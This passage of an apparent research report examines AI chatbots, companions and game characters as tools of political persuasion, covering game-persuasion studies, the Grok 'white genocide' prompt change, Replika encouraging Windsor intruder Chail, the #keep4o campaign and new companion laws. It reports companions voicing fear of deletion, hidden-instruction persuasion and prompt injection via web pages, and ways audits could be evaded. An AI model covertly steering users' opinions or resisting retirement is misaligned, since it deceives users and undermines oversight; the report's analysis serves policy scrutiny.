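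The average effect on explicit attitudes is about two-thirds of what one open conversation with a chatbot achieved on basic income, and far more than eight weeks of hints achieved, but the subjects and measures differ too much for a close comparison. Kolek and colleagues judged half of the studies to be at high risk of bias, so the true effect could well be smaller. They found little sign that researchers had left failed studies unpublished.

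The result for implicit attitudes is less secure because it comes from only 18 estimates, compared with 101 for explicit attitudes, and some experiments don't fit it. In *A Path Out* (2025), people who played as a Syrian refugee for 30 minutes reported less prejudice than people who played a mechanically similar game on another subject, but the difference in implicit attitudes wasn't statistically significant.

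A Czech experiment also found changes only in explicit attitudes. Its game covered a contested part of national history, the expulsion of the Sudeten Germans from Czechoslovakia after the Second World War. According to the abstract quoted in University XP's *Can video games change attitudes towards history*, players became more critical of the expulsion than a control group did, by 0.34 standard deviations on general questions and 0.53 on specific ones. At a later test, the effect on specific questions was still 0.44, but the effect on general questions had shrunk to 0.16 and was no longer significant.

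### Games compared with text, video and film

If playing a role makes a message more persuasive, a game should persuade people more than an article or a video on the same subject. *Investigating the Effects of a Persuasive Digital Game* reports three tests of this prediction, using the first four levels of the game Against All Odds.

| Participants | What the researchers compared the game with | Willingness to help refugees |
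|---|---|---|
| 131 university students | A television programme, a newspaper interview, or nothing | No substantial difference |
| 94 university students | A written account of the game's events, or nothing | No substantial difference |
| 161 secondary school pupils | A video of someone playing the game | Rose slightly after the video, fell slightly after the game |

The game took about 15 minutes and the texts about two and a half, so the players spent six times as long for no extra effect. They were also less absorbed than the readers. In the third experiment, players felt more strongly than viewers that they were the main character, but this made no difference to their willingness to help. The researchers suggest that working out what to do next may have distracted people from the refugees' situation, or that this particular game wasn't very good.

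Other games have done better. The same paper cites experiments with Darfur is Dying, whose players were more willing to help people in Darfur than those who read about the crisis or watched someone else play. *Play to Win Over* (2018) compared a game about forced labour in Uzbekistan's cotton fields with a YouTube clip on the same subject, with 237 participants. The game changed people's views of the workload more than the clip did, perhaps because tedious work is easier to convey by making someone do it.

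Games also have almost the same average effect as stories people only watch or hear. Rahmani and colleagues analysed 77 experiments on radio, television and film, with 24,380 participants. Compared with no message or an unrelated one, stories moved attitudes, beliefs and behaviour by an average of 0.236 standard deviations. The effect was 0.322 in laboratories but only 0.112 in field experiments, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In most game experiments, as in the laboratory ones, researchers ask people to take part, so the results may also exaggerate the effect games have at home.

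Stories weren't significantly more persuasive than factual messages with the same content, although only 14 of the experiments compared the two. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that people want to see them. The same could be true of games. A popular game can have more influence than a leaflet without being more persuasive, because millions of people will choose to spend 50 hours with it.

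### How an AI character works

An AI character usually runs on an ordinary language model that receives new instructions each time the player speaks. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) reviews 42 papers on such characters and similar agents in virtual worlds, and counts how many used each component.

| Component | What it does | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | Tells the model who the character is and how to behave | 88% |
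| Game state | Lists relevant facts, such as nearby objects or what the player is carrying | 69% |
| Short-term memory | Repeats the recent conversation | 60% |
| Long-term memory | Stores and retrieves earlier events | 31% |
| Output rules | Restrict what the model may say, for example to fit the game's world | 69% |
| Runtime guardrails | Check for unsafe content while the game is running | 5% |

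*The Double-Edged Sword of Open-Ended Interaction* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes part of a real prompt for a game character. The player is a new student organising a campus festival, and the model plays a university student the player wants to befriend. The model must stay in character, never mention AI and keep each reply to 150 characters. With each reply, it also outputs a number, usually from −5 to 15, for how much the player's remark changed the student's opinion of them. The software adds this number to a score that starts at 20. The student agrees to help with the festival when the score reaches 100, which usually takes at least six remarks.

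A designer could tell the model to award these points for almost anything, including agreement with a political opinion. Players would soon learn which responses earn points. It is less clear whether they would come to believe what they say, since people also flatter characters in scripted games just to get better equipment.

The characters in these papers would be poor at building a long relationship with a player. Most had no long-term memory, and none adapted its personality to a player from one session to the next. One system adjusted its tone to players' reactions, but only by choosing among lines that a model had written in advance. Companion apps are much better equipped to build such relationships because they keep diaries and saved memories.

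They were also slow. Systems that used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o over the internet took between about 2.6 and 15 seconds to respond, though only seven of the papers gave timings, and newer models may be faster. The review leaves out industry reports, and only 20 of the 42 papers concerned characters that players meet, so commercial games may be further along.

### How players react to them

Hsu and colleagues randomly assigned 130 people to two versions of their festival game. In one, players typed whatever they liked and a small OpenAI model answered. In the other, they chose from fixed options and received scripted replies. The AI version gave players a greater sense of autonomy, but they found it more mentally demanding, harder to use and less trustworthy, and they didn't enjoy it significantly more overall. The extra effort came partly from having to put thoughts into words and partly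 from not knowing how the character would respond. It was greatest in open-ended tasks such as building a relationship, which a persuader would probably care about most.

The two groups differed in both the type of character and how they interacted with it, since one group had to type and the other only had to click. A scripted character that accepted typed questions might have been just as tiring. The lower trust still matters for persuasion, because people are less likely to take advice from a character they don't trust.

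Some players of commercial games have manipulated the AI characters. In May 2025 Epic Games put an AI Darth Vader into Fortnite, using a recreation of the late James Earl Jones's voice, and players quickly got him to swear. Where Winds Meet, a martial-arts game from the Chinese developer Everstone Studio, has chatbot characters that players can talk to by keyboard or microphone. The game had around 190,000 simultaneous players on Steam when PC Gamer's *Wuxia MMO Where Winds Meet is full of AI chatbot NPCs* described how one player had convinced a character that he was going to be a father. Other players talk characters into completing quests for them, according to Kotaku's *Where Winds Meet Players Are Finding Clever And Sexy Ways*.

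So far, players seem to be doing most of the persuading. The developer has also limited the damage the chatbot characters can do. GamingBolt's *What's the Deal With Where Winds Meet's NPC Chatbots?* notes that they don't replace the main cast or affect the game's lore.

Two products from 2026 give AI characters a larger role. Krafton, the company behind the shooting game PUBG, has deployed PUBG Ally, a teammate that speaks with players and fights alongside them, according to the programme for the AI and Games Conference's *From NPCs to Teammates* (2026). Players have a reason to listen to a teammate, although they have little time to discuss politics during combat. In August, Koei Tecmo turned Ryza, the heroine of one of its role-playing series, into a chatbot companion, as Haddick (2026) reported in *Popular RPG Series Turns Female Protagonist Into AI Companion*. Someone who has spent dozens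 of hours with Ryza in the games might already feel attached to her when they start using the app.

### Writing the world around a subject

A publisher that wanted to turn players against a wealth tax could set a game in a town where the king has just introduced one. The blacksmith can't make the player a sword because he had to sell his tools to pay the tax. To get the sword, the player has to help him hide his savings from a tax collector, who turns out to be a thief. By the third hour, every player has dealt with the tax without finding the subject out of place.

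A scripted game can already do all this, but an AI blacksmith can also answer the player's own objections. If she says that the town needs the money for its walls, he can reply that the king spent last year's taxes on a palace. He could also correct the kind of misreading Bogost's students made, by asking what she thinks of the tax collector and arguing with her if she feels sorry for the collector. GPT-4o was more persuasive in conversation than in a written message, so these exchanges could make the game noticeably more persuasive. But the people in that comparison had agreed to discuss a real policy, while players would be talking to the blacksmith for other reasons, such as getting a sword.

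Players also know that the blacksmith and his king are invented, but this offers less protection against persuasion than one might expect. Rahmani and colleagues found that stories made purely to entertain changed people's views about as much as stories made to educate them (0.241 and 0.233 standard deviations). In the cotton-picking experiment, players who were more aware of the game's purpose changed their attitudes more, though they may have been more sympathetic to begin with.

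Fiction does seem to limit how far the effect spreads. Rahmani and colleagues note that few experiments have found stories changing people's broad values, as opposed to their views on the specific issue in the story. A story about a medieval levy might therefore leave players' opinions about modern taxes unchanged. The publisher could make the king's tax resemble a bill before parliament, but a closer resemblance would make it easier for players and journalists to see the game's purpose.

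### Cost, age ratings and dislike

Mian and colleagues calculate that a game with a million daily players, each having 50 exchanges with AI characters, would need 50 million model responses a day. Even at an illustrative price of a tenth of a cent each, these would cost $50,000 a day. A publisher could reduce the cost by running a small model on players' own machines. Studio Atelico opened early access to an engine that does this in October 2026 (Broughton, 2026, *Studio Atelico Launches the First AI Engine Built to Run On-Device*). Creative Bloq's *New AI game engine wants NPCs to remember what you did* reports that the engine also gives characters memories. But small models have tended to make less convincing characters, and one team in the review found its locally run model too weak to give characters distinct personalities.

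Age ratings give publishers another reason for caution. A studio can't promise that a game is suitable for twelve-year-olds if its characters might say almost anything. Players of the mystery game Vaudeville, for example, shared tricks for getting its characters to break their rules. Publishers will probably respond with tighter filters and narrower topics. A ban on real-world politics would make persuasion harder, but a filter that catches only swearing and sex would still let characters talk about tax.

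Many people in games also dislike the technology. Wood (2026), in *Why so many game developers don't want to use generative AI*, gathered the views of more than 30 developers, whose colleagues would have to build these characters. In RPGFan's *1P Missions*, a writer who once liked the idea of characters changing their dialogue in response to events has since turned against it. The popularity of Where Winds Meet shows that players will tolerate chatbot characters in a game they otherwise enjoy, but not that players listen to them. For now, a publisher with a political message might do better to hire a good writer and keep the dialogue scripted.

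## From single users to large populations

The argument's last premise is that someone, or the model itself, uses an app to persuade many people at once, without effective resistance. The influence could come from five sources, which need different kinds of access.

| Source | Access it needs | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | Control of the model's instructions and training, which it already has | Employees, users, outside auditors |
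| A paying advertiser or campaign | A paid place in the conversation, or web pages that the chatbot reads when it searches | The operator, rival campaigns, users if the app labels ads |
| A government | Legal or commercial power over the operator | The operator's staff, journalists |
| An intruder | A way into the operator's systems, its training data or the text the model reads | The operator's security team |
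| The model's own tendencies | None, because training has already produced them | Researchers who test the model, or at first nobody |

### Grok and South Africa

The best-known case of political influence by someone inside a chatbot's operator involves Grok, and people noticed it almost at once. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone at xAI changed the instructions for the version of Grok that replies to posts on Musk's social network, X. Grok then began making unprompted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that when one user asked Grok to confirm a baseball player's salary, it began explaining "white genocide" and an anti-apartheid song.

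The computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent Grok a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got much the same material. Newsday (2025) reported that she concluded someone had hard-coded the answers, because chatbots' answers normally vary and these made nearly identical points. Another user got a reply saying that Grok's creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic, according to SpaceDaily. The claims stopped within hours, and someone deleted many of the replies.

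xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, then blamed an "unauthorized modification" by an employee. It promised to publish Grok's instructions and to stop staff from changing them without review. It also promised a round-the-clock monitoring team, as Kachwala (2025), in *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments*, reported. But Musk often makes similar claims about South Africa himself, and xAI had also blamed an employee in February, when Grok's instructions told it to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. Outsiders can't easily check whether these changes came from the company or from one person inside it.

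Grok's replies were public, off-topic and almost identical, which made them very easy to spot. A companion's chats are private, and a more careful instruction would have it wait for a suitable opening and vary the wording for each user. The case therefore shows that people catch crude attempts quickly, but not how long a subtle one would go unnoticed. No one has measured whether Grok changed anyone's mind.

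### Advertisers, governments and intruders

Bengio and colleagues report that many companies have begun placing sponsored content in AI chats or using AI agents to sell products on their websites. A political campaign could buy the same kind of access if an operator sold it. The campaign could also bypass the operator by publishing web pages for chatbots to find and repeat. Velez and colleagues describe this as a growing concern, and think biased sources could move opinion more than the hidden instruction they tested. This method would matter less for a companion app that never searches the web.

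Most documented cases of government involvement are about stopping a chatbot from saying something. In 2017 the Chinese company Tencent withdrew two chatbots from its messaging service QQ after they gave unpatriotic answers, the Financial Times reported. One, a version of the companion XiaoIce, had said its "China dream" was to go to America. In 2025 a Turkish court ordered a ban on Grok after it insulted President Erdoğan, according to Value the Markets' *Musk's AI company scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. A government that can shut an app down could also demand less visible changes, and perhaps only a few employees would know. One country's order can also affect users elsewhere, as when Italy's regulator acted for Italian users and Replika's update changed its companions worldwide.

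An intruder could hide instructions in text the model reads, corrupt a database it relies on, or interfere with its training so that it pursues a hidden objective. Bengio and colleagues say researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but nobody has established whether outsiders could do this to a real product. Whoever stole data from Muah.AI needed only a way to copy files. To persuade the app's users, the thief would also have needed to change what the characters said without being detected.

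### Encouragement from the model itself

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Prosecutors later told a London court that he had exchanged thousands of messages with a Replika companion. When he told it that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. This is one of the few documented cases linking a companion app to political violence. But Chail was seriously ill and had been thinking about an attack before he started using the app, so the companion seems to have encouraged a plan he already had.

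Nothing suggests that anyone at Replika wanted its companion to encourage a would-be assassin. A companion that agrees with its users will encourage a royalist just as readily, so across a large population it pushes people in many directions. That could make people more extreme without moving the average opinion.

Other tendencies push everyone the same way. The clearest evidence is the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which warm models left people more inclined to believe that AI is conscious. If a popular model had such a tendency, millions of people might shift slightly in one direction, and the company might not find out unless it measured that belief.

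### The campaign to save GPT-4o

Some critics believe GPT-4o's tendencies helped produce a political movement. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*, one of them, identified as Terre, argued that the model catered to people so well that they came to resist its retirement. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a similar warning from a researcher who regarded the attachment itself as a safety concern.

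The campaign to save GPT-4o began when OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. Users protested, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers. That was the campaign's only clear victory, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI).

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT two weeks later because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Campaigners replied that free users couldn't choose it and that the software kept switching others to GPT-5. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) found that posting under the campaign's hashtag, #keep4o, peaked around the retirement date. OpenAI retired the model as planned, and two weeks later about thirty people held a vigil outside its San Francisco headquarters with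 hundreds of paper cranes.

The campaigners have since reduced their demands. They first asked OpenAI to bring the model back, then to publish its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that others could run it, and then at least to promise not to delete it. By October 2026 the main petition had 23,930 signatures and one for releasing the weights had 472. 量子位 reported that OpenAI had not responded to these requests. Developers could still use some versions of GPT-4o, but OpenAI plans to shut down the last of the dated versions on 14 January 2027.

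The campaign did affect GPT-4o's successors. OpenAI said that users' feedback had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Users attached to GPT-4o got a temporary reprieve and some product changes, but they couldn't make OpenAI keep a model that few of its customers used.

The movement was also smaller than it looked. The 61,846 posts Wu collected had more than 58 million views but came from only 6,270 accounts. People also had motives other than attachment. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, 27% of the posts from August 2025 expressed a bond with the model, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Posts that complained about losing the right to choose were more likely to frame the protest as a matter of rights. Among the posts in Wu's collection that gave a reason, 37% mentioned trust or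 the relationship and 29% mentioned users' rights.

These figures make Terre's argument hard to confirm. People who like a product, or have built their work around it, often object when a company takes it away, whether or not the product has influenced them. Some of the companions that Lee and colleagues studied expressed a fear of disappearing, which may have strengthened the protest, but nobody has measured by how much.

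The campaigners were defending something they already wanted. An operator could probably rouse such users against a law that threatened their companion much more easily than it could turn them against a wealth tax. But they might not side with the operator on other matters, since these campaigners were loyal to the model and angry at the company.

### Propaganda and recruitment in games

Armies and armed groups have used games to spread their message for more than twenty years. The US Army's recruitment game, America's Army, was an early example. In 2003 the Lebanese group Hezbollah released Special Force, a shooting game in which players fight Israeli soldiers. Both sponsors were open about their role, so players could take the source into account. People who already sympathised with the sponsor were also presumably more likely to play.

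Propagandists can also use games they don't own. In 2023 The New York Times reported that pro-Russian messages about the war in Ukraine had appeared in Minecraft, World of Tanks and Roblox, for example through battles and parades staged inside the games. The games served mainly as meeting places, and the people spreading the messages didn't need the publishers' telemetry or control of the games' characters.

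These cases show that states and armed groups consider games worth using, but are weak evidence that the games work. America's Army attracted many players, but we can't tell from registrations how many people enlisted because of it. None of these examples depended on an AI character that knew the player or had become their friend.

Evidence from other media gives some reason to doubt that AI has made much difference here so far. Bengio and colleagues report that real-world attempts to influence people with AI are documented but not yet widespread. AI companies that investigated influence operations using their models found little sign that people had shared the content widely. A game publisher wouldn't depend on sharing, because players would encounter the message while playing.

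### How many people an app could move

A rough estimate of an app's influence needs only three numbers:

people moved = users × share reached × effect

Suppose a companion app has 10 million adult users and its operator wants them to support a policy. The table uses the effects that Velez and colleagues measured for basic income payments.

| | Covert hints | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 10 million |
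| Share reached | 100% | 5% |
| Effect (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| People moved | 100,000 | 105,000 |
| Range | −160,000 to 370,000 | 84,500 to 124,500 |

The share for covert hints is 100% because the one-point effect is already an average over everyone whose assistant had the secret instruction, including the 40% who never came across the subject. The range extends below zero, so the hints could have no effect or backfire.

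The 5% for open conversations is an assumption, and the range in that column doesn't reflect how uncertain it is. In one week of September 2026, about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. Only 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. These are shares of conversations, so the share of people who ever discuss politics could be much higher. But if only 1% of the app's users had the open conversation, it would move 21,000 people.

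Both calculations use effects from a general assistant, so they leave out how a companion's relationship with its users might strengthen or weaken those effects. They also don't account for the effects fading over time. If only two-fifths of the effect remained after a month, as in the large British experiment by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, the 105,000 would shrink to 42,000. Saying in a survey that you support a policy is also easier than voting for it, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more divisive issues.

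A hundred thousand votes could decide a close election, but only if they were cast where they could change the result. A state or region with 3% of the app's users would have about 3,000 of the 100,000 people persuaded. An operator could concentrate on that region, but to gain more than a few thousand extra supporters there, it would have to reach more people or persuade each of them more effectively.

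### What it would cost

In an early estimate, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) put the cost of persuading one voter at $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign advertising (*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*).

Most of the money went on getting people to talk. The researchers spent $199.74 on Facebook-style advertisements through Meta and got 55 conversations, or $3.68 each once they had added five cents for running the model. They assumed that each conversation would raise support by five percentage points, roughly what they had measured after a month, so it took about 20 conversations to persuade one person:

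$3.68 ÷ 0.05 ≈ $74

Paying people a dollar to chat reduced the figure to $53, and recruiting them through a survey company reduced it to $48.

The comparison with advertising is much less reliable. Chen, Kalla and colleagues assumed that a video advertisement would have only 1% of its survey effect in the real world, which was the lowest guess among 12 experts, but they didn't reduce the chatbot's effect at all. With the experts' median guess of 14%, advertising would cost about $7 per voter, far less than the chatbot. But they tested older models, and newer ones have had larger immediate effects on the same policy, which would make chatbots cheaper if those effects last.

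Chatbots were also harder to use on a large scale. Of 8,253 people who saw the ad offering a dollar, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. The researchers calculated that showing the ad to 130 million Americans would yield about 57,000 votes.

A companion app wouldn't need to recruit anyone. If some of its users were willing to discuss politics, the operator would pay only to run the model. At five cents a conversation and the same five-point effect, that comes to a dollar per person persuaded. Lost subscriptions would cost the operator more if users disliked being lobbied.

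### What would give it away

An operator can change millions of conversations with one instruction. A political party using human canvassers would have to tell thousands of people what to say, and one of them would probably talk to a journalist. Each user also sees only her own chats, so she can't tell whether her companion's remark about a senator was a chance output or the result of an instruction that applies to all users.

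Bad advice from people tends to cancel out to some extent, because one friend is too cautious and another too rash. If one model advises everyone, its errors all push people in the same direction. Friends who use the same app will get the same slanted advice from their own companions, and may take the agreement as confirmation.

However, a company that wants to persuade people covertly still has to put the message in the chatbot's replies. Velez and colleagues point out that auditors could send a chatbot the same questions repeatedly and look for answers that become more political. This would work well for detecting an instruction that applies to everyone, but it could miss one that depends on what the companion remembers about a user, unless the auditors also built up accounts with realistic histories.

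Competition also limits an operator's influence. Users hear opposing views from the news, their families and perhaps another chatbot, and anyone who felt manipulated could switch to a competing app. In the basic-income experiment, even restrained hints made people slightly less willing to keep using the assistant. Attachment might weaken this check by making it painful to leave. Only 2.3% of the #keep4o posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o, although people ready to switch had less reason to post under that hashtag.

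But attached users also pay close attention to how their companion talks. In September 2025, people who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that ChatGPT was answering some of their emotional messages with a different model. OpenAI had mentioned this plan in a post earlier that month, but its head of ChatGPT had to explain the switching publicly after users complained. People who can detect a change of model from a few replies might well notice if a familiar character's politics changed. They would see no such change in a new character whose opinions had been slanted from the first conversation.

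## What the law requires

An operator that secretly changed its companion's politics would probably not break any of the American laws on AI companions. These laws mostly deal with suicide, children, and whether users know they are talking to a machine. Twelve states have passed one, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). In autumn 2026, California and New York each added a second, stricter law for minors.

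| Law | In force | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| New York's first companion law | 5 November 2025 | All users |
| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | All users, with extra duties to minors |
| Hawaii's SB 3001 | 14 July 2026 | All users, with extra duties to minors |
| Oregon's and Washington's laws | 1 January 2027 | All users, with extra duties to minors |
| New York's S. 9051-B | 1 January 2027 | Minors |
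| California's SB 1119 | Mostly 1 July 2027 | Minors |
| Idaho's and Nebraska's laws | 1 July 2027 | All users, with extra duties to minors |

Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists the dates for Idaho and Nebraska, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* lists those for the three West Coast states. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Iowa and Rhode Island also take effect in 2027.

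### Telling users that they are talking to a machine

All twelve states require some form of disclosure. New York's first law, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), requires a notice at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and another at least every three hours if the conversation continues. An operator that doesn't comply risks a penalty of up to $15,000 a day. California requires less for adults. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), an operator must notify them only if a reasonable person would otherwise mistake the companion for a human. Washington goes furthest because it also requires operators to stop a chatbot from telling any user that it is human.

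A similar duty in the European Union's AI Act applies from 2 August 2026. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is already obvious. It is obvious to most people who download Replika, so the rule probably changes little for them.

These notices tell the user that she is talking to an AI, but they don't have to disclose who wrote the AI's instructions or what that person wants from her.

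### Minors

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's second law on 28 October 2026. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features". With a minor, a chatbot may not:

- suggest that it is a human or living character, or that it feels human emotions
- state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
- give personal opinions or make emotional appeals
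- flatter the user
- ask about the user's emotions unprompted
- use health or other personal information from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours before
- deceive minors about being a machine without feelings
- simulate companionship in any other way that the attorney general bans by regulation
- promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse
- encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help
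- put engagement ahead of its own safety guardrails
- produce sexually explicit material

The law covers almost any generative AI that holds a conversation, so it applies to ChatGPT as well as to Replika. An operator must check that a user is an adult before offering these features, and it can't just take the user's word for it. Each violation can cost up to $25,000.

In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Levy (2026) quotes the head of the watchdog group Common Sense Media calling the law the strongest of its kind in the country. He also quotes Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, who doubts that anyone can tell "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Her doubt is reasonable. If a fifteen-year-old asks whether her essay is any good and the chatbot replies "I think the opening is strong", it has given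 an opinion and possibly flattered her. A maths tutor chatbot that remembers from an earlier session that a pupil panics about fractions might break the rule on memory. The Business Council, New York's business lobby, complained in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools. That seems exaggerated, but cautious companies may well give teenagers a much blander chatbot, or none.

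California relies more on risk assessments and default settings. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that the law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. According to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified companion, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. If it lets children use the companion, it must by default turn off notifications and limit children to an hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.

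Independent auditors must check compliance by 1 January 2029 and every two years after that, but companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. All companion apps together were expected to earn far less than that in 2025, so most specialist companion companies will probably be exempt until then, while OpenAI, Google and Meta won't be. The risk assessment covers only physical, financial and severe psychological harm, intrusions on privacy, and discrimination, so a company doesn't have to find out whether its companion changes teenagers' politics.

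SB 1119 also seems to leave a six-month gap. It deletes SB 243's duties to known minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break, and sets no separate date for the deletion. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, but the new safeguards start on 1 July 2027, so on a plain reading neither the old duties nor the new safeguards apply in the first half of that year.

### Manipulative features

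Several laws now deal with the kind of farewell that De Freitas and colleagues studied. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) forbids operators to let a companion discourage known minors from leaving. From July 2027, California will require reasonable measures to stop companions from discouraging breaks, praising children excessively, expressing romantic interest in them or encouraging them to rely on the companion for emotional support. An app in Honolulu can't tell a user it knows is sixteen, "Please don't leave, I need you!", but these provisions don't stop it from saying the same to an adult. The hint about "one more thing", which kept people longest, is a harder case because an operator could argue that it raises curiosity without discouraging anyone from leaving.

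Only some of the rules depend on intent. Hawaii bans giving minors points at unpredictable intervals "with the intent to encourage increased engagement". A company that tests fifty reward schedules and keeps the most profitable one might deny any such intent, although its test results would weaken that denial. California defines a dark pattern by its effect on the user's autonomy, so the definition doesn't depend on intent, but SB 1119 bans dark patterns only in the menus and controls for its own safety features.

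The broadest rule is European, and it protects adults too. Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if several conditions hold together:

1. The technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour.
2. It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
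3. They take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

A companion that talked a depressed user out of taking medication could meet all four conditions. Keeping a user chatting for 26 more seconds would not meet the last one, significant harm. A separate provision bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social and economic circumstances, but it doesn't list loneliness. It also applies only where significant harm is likely.

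The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with dark patterns and addictive design more generally. It planned to publish a proposal in late 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on it, so the act imposes no duties yet.

China's internet regulator went further in its December 2025 draft rules on human-like AI. The rules would forbid providers from using emotional traps to push users of any age into unreasonable decisions, and would require a reminder after two hours of continuous use. They would also ban content that endangers national security or social stability, so they would protect users from manipulation by companies while giving the state more control over what companions say.

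### Data and memory

From July 2027, operators in California may not sell a child's data or use what the child says about themselves to target advertising. They may still show a labelled ad based on interest the child has expressed in a product during the current session. Memory of earlier conversations must be off by default, with looser rules for those aged 16 and 17.

New York's rule is stricter. If the user who dreads phoning her brother were sixteen and lived in Buffalo, her companion app wouldn't be allowed to bring him up the next day. This should protect her privacy but may do little to prevent attachment. In Google DeepMind's five-day trial, people felt about as close to a chatbot without memory as to one with it.

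Adults have more protection in Europe, where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to everyone's personal data. Italy's data protection authority used it in April 2025 to fine Luka, Replika's maker, €5 million. The authority found that Luka hadn't identified a legal basis for its processing, that its privacy policy was inadequate, and that in early 2023 it had no way to check users' ages even though it claimed to exclude minors. It also found fault with the age checks Luka had introduced since. None of these grounds concerned manipulation, so a company could correct all these failings and still run a companion app that guilt-trips its users.

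### Purchases

SB 1119 requires reasonable measures to stop a companion from asking a child for gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". IAPP's *As chatbots go mainstream, new laws proliferate* describes a similar rule for minors in Washington. Neither rule covers adults, so neither would have helped the woman whose app charged for extra messages and whose AI boyfriend blocked her after arguments.

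The most specific guidance for games comes from the EU, whose network of consumer authorities published principles on in-game currencies in March 2025. Under them, companies should show prices in real money, avoid making players buy more currency than they need, and respect the usual 14-day right to cancel. A shop that sells coins only in packs of 1,000 would have to let a player buy the 1,100 she needs for a costume, and tell her that it costs about $11. The principles interpret existing consumer law and aren't a new law, so a company that disagrees could argue its case in court.

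American regulators have relied on general consumer law, as in the settlements over Fortnite and Genshin Impact.

### Which chatbots count

Even a strict rule doesn't cover products outside its definition, so companies have lobbied over the definitions. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, an investigation for NPR, reports that technology companies have been pushing for wording in state chatbot rules that would exclude some of their most important products. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared similar bills in six states and found that all but Georgia's excluded chatbots built into another service. Such a clause could exempt Meta's assistant, which people reach through Instagram, while covering a small company whose chatbot is its only product. The bills also limited victims' ability to sue.

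A definition based on purpose can have much the same result. Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (2026) describes one model, traced to a federal bill called the GUARD Act, that depends on whether the developer designed or marketed the system to simulate a relationship. New York's first law exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT qualifies for this exemption. Yet the British survey by Kirk and colleagues found that most people who turn to AI for company use general-purpose systems like ChatGPT.

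Other states have closed this route. Eichen explains in *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* that laws in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any publicly available service that mainly simulates human conversation. New York's second law exempts a research or productivity tool only if it can't talk about anything else. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for that law, stressed that the industry had not written it.

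Industry involvement doesn't always produce a weak law. SB 1119 builds on a ballot initiative that OpenAI and Common Sense Media had backed and then halted, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. OpenAI supported the final version, which applies to any chatbot capable of meeting a user's social needs and so almost certainly covers ChatGPT. OpenAI may have preferred rules it could accept to the ones New York was considering.

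### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

No federal law deals specifically with AI companions. The Center for Industry Self-Regulation's *AI Chatbot Companions* describes two federal bills, the GUARD Act, which would ban companions for minors, and the CHATBOT Act, which would give parents more oversight. States have been much more active. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states during 2026.

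In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test AI companions for harm to young people and how they make money from engagement. The orders were part of a study and imposed no new rules. The commission can still act against any of these companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and state attorneys general have similar powers. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that it had hurt children and deceived adults.

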